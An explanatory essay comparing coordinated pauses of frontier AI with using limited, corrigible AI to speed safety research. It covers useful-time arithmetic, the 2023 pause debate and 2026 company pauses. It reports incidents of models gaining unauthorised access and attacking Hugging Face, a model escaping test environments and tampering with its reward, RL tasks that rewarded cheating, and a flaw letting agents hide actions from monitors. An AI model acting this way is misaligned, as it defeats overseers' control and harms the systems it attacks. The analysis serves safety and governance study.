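# Delaying advanced AI by agreement or speeding safety research with limited AI: which gains more useful time?

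## The two routes and how to count useful time

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm as they become more capable. Its central branch, alignment research, is the study of how to build systems whose aims match what people want from them. This work is slow, while frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, release stronger ones every few months. Some researchers see a realistic possibility that a company will build AI able to take control from humanity before anyone knows how to make such AI safe.

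Two routes could gain time for that research. Coordinated delay means slowing or halting the development of more capable AI through an agreement among companies, national rules or a treaty. Limited AI assistance means doing or speeding up safety research with AI systems that accept correction and that their developers keep below a dangerous level of capability. Some advocates of delay would abandon technical alignment work and put all their effort into an international ban. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports delay but thinks they are wrong to abandon that work. He sees the main purpose of a delay as making room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research that AIs carry out.

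In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats it as control over when developers in one country, or everywhere, reach a given level of capability. The delays under discussion vary enormously in length. Among the longest is the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040.

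A company can also slow down alone if it has a lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A company six months ahead can spend at most six months on safety before a rival catches up. Coordination is attractive because it could make the delay longer than the lead.

In one example of limited AI assistance, a safety researcher uses a language model that finished training nine months ago and is less capable than newer models. The researcher asks it to test whether a monitoring program can catch other models hiding errors in code. Overnight it writes the test cases, runs several hundred trials and drafts a report. In the morning the researcher notices that the trials were too easy, halts the job, rewrites the instructions and has a colleague retrain the model to flag weak tests. The model stops when asked, keeps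 no hidden copy of itself and does nothing to weaken the retraining. Researchers call such a system corrigible, meaning that it lets its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down and does not work against them.

The same model is capability-limited: it can write code and run experiments, but it lacks the skill to corrupt the results in ways its overseers would miss. The AI Futures Project has suggested a similar rule, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research, partly because this would delay when AIs can sabotage that research or align the next model to themselves. The limit is meant to protect people if corrigibility fails. A model may accept every correction in tests and still resist when resistance could succeed, and people are more likely to survive that failure with a weaker model. But a weaker model also does less research.

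### Counting in months of research

Calendar time is a poor measure of what either route gains. A few hundred people directing thousands of capable AI agents would do far more research in twelve months than the same people working unaided. Carlsmith argues that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a delay that relied on them alone would have to be very long if the problem turns out to be hard. But the length of the delay still matters when AIs do most of the work, because they also need time to do it.

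A better unit is useful time, meaning the safety research that people and AI systems can do before dangerous AI arrives, counted in months of work at today's unassisted pace. If AI help lets a team finish in one month what would otherwise take two, that month counts as two. The research multiplier is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it, which is two in this example. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, uses the term "uplift" for the same quantity on the software side of AI development.

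The multipliers for safety research and capability research (the work of making AI more powerful) may differ a good deal, partly because AI does best on work whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, in software engineering, the length of task at which AIs succeed half the time is around 20 times greater on easily checked tasks than on the standard test suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Much capability research can be checked easily with benchmark scores, but nobody has an easy way to check that a model has no hidden aims. This is a reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more, though Redwood's comparison does not cover safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of both, in which case some of the help with safety work will also help capability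 work.

Multipliers grow as AI improves, and they could grow most between two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project. The first, Automated Coder, is reached when AI fully automates software engineering. In the plain version the group gave in August 2026, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than go without AI for coding. Under the more exact test in the group's 2025 model, the AI alone, using 5% of a company's computing power, would be as productive as the company's human coders working without AI. The second milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The corresponding test is whether the system, with a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs that exist in the US today.

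The AI Futures Project thinks a month of delay between these milestones is worth more than a month before them, because haste is riskier at that stage and the available AIs are smarter and can do more of the alignment work. This is in some tension with the idea of limited assistance, because the systems that speed up safety research the most are also the hardest to keep below a dangerous level. Overseers therefore cannot simply wait for the best assistant and then pause development.

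### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the works named here. Suppose dangerous AI is T months away at the present pace, so researchers working without AI help have T months to work. A delay of D months gives them D more months.

Assistance changes two things at once. It multiplies the speed of safety research by m. It also multiplies the speed of capability research by c, because companies use the same systems to build their successors. Dangerous AI then arrives after T/c months, and researchers get through m months' worth of work in each of them. They do mT/c months of work in all, and the gain over the original T is

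T(m/c − 1).

With both routes together, capability research runs for T/c months and stands still for D months, while safety research continues at the pace m throughout. The gain is

mT/c + mD − T.

Take 24 months left, a delay of 12 months, a safety multiplier of 2 and a capability multiplier of 1.5.

| Route | Months until dangerous AI | Pace of safety research | Work done, in unassisted months | Gain |
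|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Delay alone | 36 | 1 | 36 | 12 |
| Assistance alone | 16 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Both | 28 | 2 | 56 | 32 |

The combined gain is 32, which is 12 more than the sum of the separate gains, because assisted research continues during the delay. Twelve calendar months at double pace produce 24 months of work. If the agreement also banned the use of capable models for safety research, the pace would return to 1 for those twelve months and the combined gain would fall to 20. Carlsmith therefore argues that a regime that counts on automated alignment research has to allow enough computing power for it and access to sufficiently capable models.

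How much useful time assistance alone gains depends on the ratio of m to c. When the two are equal, assistance gains nothing. If both are 2, for example, researchers work twice as fast but have half as long. When c is larger, assistance loses time. With 24 months left, m at 1.5 and c at 2, researchers get six months' less work done than if nobody had used AI. To match a twelve-month delay from the same starting point, m would have to be one and a half times c. A high m is valuable even when c equals it, provided there is also a delay, because researchers then do m months of work in each month of the delay.

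The gain from assistance alone also shrinks in proportion to T, while the gain from delay stays the same. If the time left is halved to 12 months, assistance gains 4 months, delay still gains 12, and both together gain 28. Several forecasters moved towards shorter estimates in late 2026. The AI Futures Project said in the title of its 10 November update that the intelligence explosion, a phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would probably come in 2027 after all. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months on the present course and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Zvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. If these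 shorter estimates are roughly right, 24 months is a high value for T.

Large values of m need a correction for serial work, meaning steps that must follow one another and that extra labour cannot shorten much, such as waiting for a training run or a reviewer. If nobody can speed up a share p of a project, and AI speeds up the rest m times, the overall multiplier is

1/(p + (1 − p)/m).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With p at 0.3 and m at 10, the serial part of a ten-month project still takes three months, while the other seven months shrink to 0.7. The project takes 3.7 months, so the overall multiplier is 2.7. However fast the assistant became, the multiplier could not exceed about 3.3.

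Capability research also has serial work, and a modest difference between the two fields' serial shares can determine whether AI assistance gains or loses useful time. Suppose AI speeds up everything except the serial steps tenfold in both fields, and the serial share is 0.3 in safety research but 0.2 in capability research. Safety research then speeds up 2.7 times and capability research 3.6 times, so with 24 months left, assistance alone loses almost six months of useful time. The real shares are unknown. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model includes related limits on capability research. In that model, a hundredfold increase in coding labour has only about the same effect as making the coders ten times faster, and further gains in automated coding matter less and less as computing power for experiments runs short.

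### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas give every month of research equal weight. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a delay to be the most valuable, since researchers would make the easiest gains first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt, think solving alignment will take people smarter than today's geniuses, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith guesses that the biological versions of that plan would take more than a decade. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, extra months of ordinary alignment research are worth little at any multiplier. AI-written research can also contain mistaken or sabotaged results that look like progress until somebody catches them.

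Waiting is also dangerous. The hazard is the chance per month of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Carlsmith uses yearly figures of 0.75% for an average person's risk of dying and 0.1% for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His calculation assumes that the delay works perfectly, and the case for delay weakens if existing AI makes pandemics easier to engineer.

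A delay can also create an overhang, a buildup of chips, data or methods that makes progress faster once the delay ends. The AI Futures Project warns that even under a full pause on training, companies might generate data for later use, and their engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. If the overhang shortened the period after a twelve-month pause by four months, the delay alone would gain eight months of useful time instead of twelve. If research were running at double pace, losing those four months would mean losing eight months of work at the normal pace.

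Better methods can also shorten a delay by helping developers outside the agreement catch up. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, an outside developer with a tenth of the paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because less work would go into capabilities and less computing power would be available for experiments, but automated AI research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries controlling computing power could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that decades would be much harder.

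Judging a pledge, rule, forecast or experiment therefore means asking how much time it gains, how much safety work researchers and their AI systems can do in that time, and what could cancel the gain.

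## The pause debate of 2022 and 2023: is time without capable models usable?

A month of delay gains a month of safety research only if researchers have something useful to do during that time. People who worry about AI risk argued over this in 2022 and 2023, when the available models were far weaker than today's.

In late 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated on LessWrong, an online forum, that about 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly. They thought the share should fall to about half, with the rest "buying time" through work that would make AI companies slower or more careful. Examples included explaining the risks to company staff, building tests that reveal when a model is dangerous, and running experiments that produce concrete examples of theoretical risks. They expected human-level AI within 5 to 15 years and doubted that existing alignment methods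 would work on it.

Larsen and colleagues mainly argued that someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year, while someone who does alignment research adds only one person's output. They thought working on delay would especially suit people of middling research ability, because it would give more time to the best researchers, who might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They roughly estimated that an hour spent on delaying AI would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They preferred time gained shortly before powerful AI arrives, partly because researchers could then use AI assistants.

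They also worried that if only the careful companies slowed down, a less careful one might get to powerful AI first. Larsen thought this was the strongest argument against buying time, although the group guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less cautious competitors.

A follow-up, *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), listed specific projects. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected in the comments that about half of them would do more harm than good if done poorly, which he thought likely. He considered the other half worthwhile, but thought the way to do them was to join a safety or governance team inside an AI company. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two had given him an argument that he did not find clearly flawed. If hundreds of people tried to persuade AI researchers,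 he expected them to spread false beliefs, and at best those beliefs would happen to slow AI development.

Shah's sample was small and he was the only judge. Another commenter answered that alignment researchers had never needed to make a polished case and could probably learn to make one in one to three months. But this reply doesn't refute Shah's main point, which was about scale. Although a few skilled people might gain time by these means, it doesn't follow that half the field could.

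### The head-count objection

Another critic guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI, and inferred that buying time was, naively, 100 times less efficient than technical work. By this reasoning, anyone who chose to buy time would have to be 100 times better at it than at technical work.

The ratio alone does not prove this, because the value of a delay depends on how many safety researchers can use it. If there are 300, all equally productive, the field loses one person-year when one of them leaves alignment for a year. A delay of 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day, makes up for that loss, however many people are advancing AI.

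The difficulty of getting a delay depends partly on how many of the 30,000 people working on AI must be persuaded. Suppose AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, and the only way to slow it is to persuade them individually to stop for a year. To delay AI by 1/300 of a year, one person would have to persuade 100 of them, so the critic's ratio is about right for this method. The ratio is wrong for a law, or for a test that makes a company hold back a model, since either can slow thousands of people at once. The critic later added a better argument, that resistance to a slowdown grows with the number of people whose living depends on AI.

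The same arithmetic weakens the case for the proposal as a whole. Cutting the share of direct alignment work from 80% to 50% would move 90 of the 300 researchers off it. Over ten years, those 90 would have done 900 person-years of research. The remaining 150 would need six extra years to make up for that, which is a long delay to expect from outreach and testing.

The delay required falls sharply if researchers differ greatly in productivity. If 30 of the 150 who stay are each 50 times as productive as the median, and everyone who leaves is at the median, less than seven months would be enough. The case for buying time therefore depends heavily on who leaves, and Larsen and colleagues conceded that it seemed extremely hard to tell who would turn out to be exceptional, even among the top tenth of junior researchers.

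### The six-month letter

The best-known attempt to gain time was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It was published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

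No leading company announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and OpenAI kept building on GPT-4. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and released it in December. Musk himself launched an AI company, xAI, in July. The letter may have made politicians take the subject more seriously, but there is no sign that it gained any calendar time, so it provides no evidence of what researchers would have done with six months.

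### Belrose's natural experiment

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of how models work internally) at the research group EleutherAI, argued against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She wrote that alignment research depends on feedback, with researchers trying a method on a system, seeing where it fails and correcting it. A pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She thought people could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have little left to learn from them.

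Belrose claimed that the field had already tried doing safety research without capable models. Before OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. She said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. She also considered "assistance games", Russell's programme for building AI that learns what people want by helping them, mostly irrelevant to modern systems.

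Belrose contrasted this with later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. Methods like this arguably made models more capable as well as better behaved. Belrose took that as support for her view, because if alignment and capability work are almost inseparable, stopping one may stall the other. She expected a pause to bring a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became entrenched because nobody could test them.

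This comparison is seriously confounded as a natural experiment because the arrival of general models was only one of several changes around 2020. Earlier alignment research had few people and little money, and much of it was mathematics or philosophy. Later work was mostly experimental and often took place inside the companies that built the models. A researcher who had studied the inner workings of DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero said in the debate that he would value one year of progress at the 2023 pace over ten years of work from before 2018. If the field was five times larger in 2023, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the growth in researchers alone would account for a factor of five, leaving a factor of two for better models, more money and better methods together.

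Capable models probably caused some of that growth, because they made the problem look urgent and gave newcomers something to work on. This supports Belrose's account of why the field improved, but it supports her case against a pause much less, since researchers who had already joined would not have to leave when training stopped.

Early safety research also achieved more than Belrose suggested. She had cited Shah's reviews as evidence against assistance games, but Shah replied that he did not think assistance games were mostly irrelevant, and that Russell's research centre at Berkeley had done a lot of the early work on RLHF. Alex Turner, another researcher she cited, agreed with her, though with only moderate confidence. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a version of RLHF in 2017, three years before GPT-3, after trying it on video games and simulated robots. One of her main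 examples of progress therefore came partly from the period she dismissed, although the method's usefulness only became clear with large language models. Early researchers had good ideas along with bad ones, and few ways of telling them apart.

Her claim about inseparability also proves less than it appears to. The 2023 letter would have stopped the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers could still have applied RLHF to GPT-4, tested it for dangerous behaviour and studied its internal workings. They would have lost the chance to check whether a method that worked on GPT-4 also worked on its successor. That check matters, but it comes late in a project, so losing it would not have stopped most of the earlier work. A badly designed pause could do more damage. Belrose warned that governments might make safety researchers seek approval in case their results also advanced capabilities,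 which would slow safety work during the months set aside for it.

### Working on the models that already exist

A more basic difference between a pause and the years before GPT-3 is that researchers in a pause would still have the models already built. Several people made this point in reply to Belrose. One guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses in alignment and interpretability, or about five years of empirical work. Another thought there was plenty to do for the next six months, after which developers could allow some further progress and test the results on better models. Neither showed how much of this work would carry over to more dangerous systems.

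The disagreement is largely about how well anyone understood GPT-4. Belrose found it hard to imagine how the model could be substantially more aligned. She treated "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce harmful answers, as a separate problem, since even good people can be manipulated. Her critics thought RLHF might only have taught the model to play a pleasant character, without revealing what it would aim at in unfamiliar situations. Belrose also argued that developers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and change every number in a neural network. One critic compared a trained network to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and another said that it took weeks or months to work out what tiny parts of much older models were doing. If the critics were right, researchers in 2023 had years of work to do even without new models.

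Belrose's second objection did not depend on the quality of research. Most pause proposals left hardware development alone, so she expected a large overhang if a long pause ended all at once. The computing power a given sum buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times greater after ten years. At that rate, it would grow only about 15% in six months, the minimum pause the letter requested, so the objection has little force against that request. It is much stronger against a pause that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, doubted that they could do so within decades, let alone six months, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination.

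Some advocates replied that they wanted a stopgap while governments negotiated lasting international rules, which could then lift restrictions gradually. They said they had never wanted a pause with a fixed end date. Belrose thought governments were unlikely to agree on such rules, and feared that a global body strong enough to enforce them might become a permanent tyranny.

The argument has since revived. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), an advocate of pausing considers a pause fairly likely after a string of incidents, chiefly the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the advocate became more wary of pausing after talking with a contributor to the research group Anima Labs.

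Belrose's restriction to GPT-4 no longer applies, because researchers in a pause that began today would have far more capable models to study, and some of those models could run alignment experiments themselves. The years before 2020 are a reason to discount time gained before any general model exists, but they are a poor guide to the value of a pause now, because nobody then had a capable model to keep working on. The 2023 debate also left open how quickly researchers would run out of useful findings from a fixed set of models. That depends on whether the most dangerous behaviour already appears, at least in a mild form, in models people can safely study. If it appears only in stronger systems, researchers in a long pause would eventually be in something like their position before GPT-3, preparing for systems they could not yet test.

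## Voluntary pauses and pledges by AI companies in 2026

No leading company paused in response to the 2023 letter, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work several times. Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests or training. The companies acted separately. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, which requires every driver to slow down, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do so.

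| Began | Company | What stopped | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses in training | About a month later |
| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks later |
| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | Some time before 31 August |
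| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks later, for most of it |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a language model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

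### OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

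Most of this was security engineering, which can contain a dangerous model but reveals little about whether the model is aligned. OpenAI also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour before proceeding.

The restrictions delayed both safety and capability projects. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had yet to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first, which gave that work a head start. Smaller-scale training continued. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human work, so capability researchers still had plenty of help from agents.

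The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That was 38 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the hold lasted at most that long if it was a response to the attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described it as the product of the company's largest training run so far. The release is weak evidence against a delay, because the run on hold was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI said it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the original schedule.

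Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in an OpenAI test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credited Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so the pause may have contributed little. Before the end of September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that OpenAI wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does not necessarily slow frontier development, since a company can still use an unreleased model to build its successor.

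OpenAI's new monitoring could slow the company more than the two-week halt did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer that monitored every job could complete only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as many jobs, losing about two months of such work over a year. The real delay is probably smaller, because OpenAI can buy more chips and some of its research doesn't need monitored models. Monitoring would also slow safety researchers who use those models.

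The September pause was broader but shorter than August's. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days later, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

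During those days, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed. OpenAI thus combined the two routes on a small scale, using AI for safety work while its own capability training was paused. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither METR nor Redwood Research had checked the repairs.

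### Anthropic

In early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, its largest known transfer of staff to security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It did so because its Mythos model was an attractive target for attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing quickly. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had returned by early summer. Axios reported the transfer together with the summer pauses in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which makes the move look like a response to the July incidents, although it came before them.

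Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL tasks for about a month. It had been producing tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repair. The freeze applied to changes in the tasks, so training may have continued.

A later Anthropic experiment suggests why these repairs matter. The company deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training behaved much better, as did several public models. The April freeze is therefore the best example from 2026 of a pause that may have improved a company's models as well as its security, although Anthropic admits that some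 faulty tasks still got through.

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Pausing this safety work reduced the immediate risk but also delayed the discovery of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) for several weeks. Engineers used the time to build a monitor that blocks a model's escape attempts before they run, and to isolate test systems better. By 31 August, outside evaluations and most RL had resumed, though some high-risk tasks still needed manual review or a better monitor.

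The November delay had no such trigger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Before training began, he wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

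*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. These transfers could matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks, but 100 person-years if they stay for a year, and capability research loses their labour for as long as they stay. But smaller research projects inside Anthropic continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

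Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If pretraining had sped up equally, a six-week delay would hold back as much progress as twelve weeks would have in late 2025. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but UA.News also noted other good news for the shares that day, including their addition to a major index, so the rise is poor evidence that the delay cost the company little.

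Anthropic added an experimental rule for every new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training ends, the company will not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones, Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Safety researchers may use it immediately, so the model speeds up their work before capability researchers get the same help.

The resulting delay is probably small. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would raise the capability research multiplier from 2 to 2.5. If capability researchers had to wait two weeks for it, they would lose the equivalent of one week's unassisted work, which they would make up in about three days once they had the model. The rule would matter more if the wait were longer or the model brought a much bigger jump in speed.

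### Whether the frontier slowed

A company that pauses alone uses up its lead, so these pauses may have delayed the frontier by less than they delayed each company's own next model. A company with a one-month lead that stops for six weeks delays the frontier by only one month, and a company already behind may not delay it at all. Anthropic's remark about leads of a few months suggests that one company can delay the frontier a little with pauses of this length, but cannot keep repeating them for long.

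Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a fixed delay was the wrong standard. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that she took pacing to mean companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. On that view, an eleven-day pause succeeds if the repairs take eleven days, but it is unresolved who decides when they are complete. In August and September the companies decided for themselves, under commercial pressure to resume. OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively.

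### Getting competitors to slow together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed an earlier scheme that would have left less to each company's judgement. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would study the danger, add safeguards and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or law.

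The events of summer 2026 somewhat resembled this scheme. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and Anthropic paused because of what it found. But neither company had to respond to the other's failure, and they shared no threshold for restarting.

Many of their employees wanted something firmer. "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter calling on the US government to help pace AI development internationally, had more than 1,100 signatures by 30 July, including those of Amodei and several chief scientists. According to the AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics called the letter naive about China, suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors, and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The later pauses partly support the last criticism, because they showed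 that companies can stop a good deal of work on their own. The better argument for involving governments is that each company's lead over its competitors limits how long it can pause.

Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He agreed with Belrose that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not deceive or act independently in ways worth studying, but he thought current models offered almost endless material for alignment research. He believed the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous and researchers used that time well.

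The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

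Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which delays nothing by itself. That step is useful because it makes a later promise to slow down believable, since outsiders could see whether a company kept its promise. The second and third steps would have to provide almost all of the year or two. To delay by one year, Anthropic would need eight or nine delays as long as November's, and its rivals would have to slow down by as much.

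OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days after the essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Amodei wants rules that bind all frontier developers because he thinks one careless company could endanger everyone, even if others delay their own models.

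Outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Partial access may still be useful, as METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI suggest. However, it is weaker support for an agreement to slow down, because competitors would worry about what the evaluators could not see.

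President Trump and six technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but does not require any delay. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Anthropic had itself weakened an earlier promise to stop developing stronger models if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it, and Anthropic would no longer pause on those grounds without a significant lead over competitors. The old promise was never fully binding, because Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the November delay shows that the company will sometimes wait even in a close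 race. But competitors can't rely on a delay that Anthropic is free to end. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, published by Diario TI, reported that Amodei presented the company's latest voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked at one level before moving to the next. They also wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind reckless ones. The limits could cause long delays if safety research lagged, but the proposal did not specify what would happen to a company that ignored them, according to the Chinese version of UA.News's article.

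Competition law is a further obstacle, because authorities could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. UA.News reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Without a change in the law or explicit government approval, companies can coordinate on audits and safety standards more easily than on a delay. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, rejects the need for a slowdown.

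## Proposed US rules for slowing frontier companies

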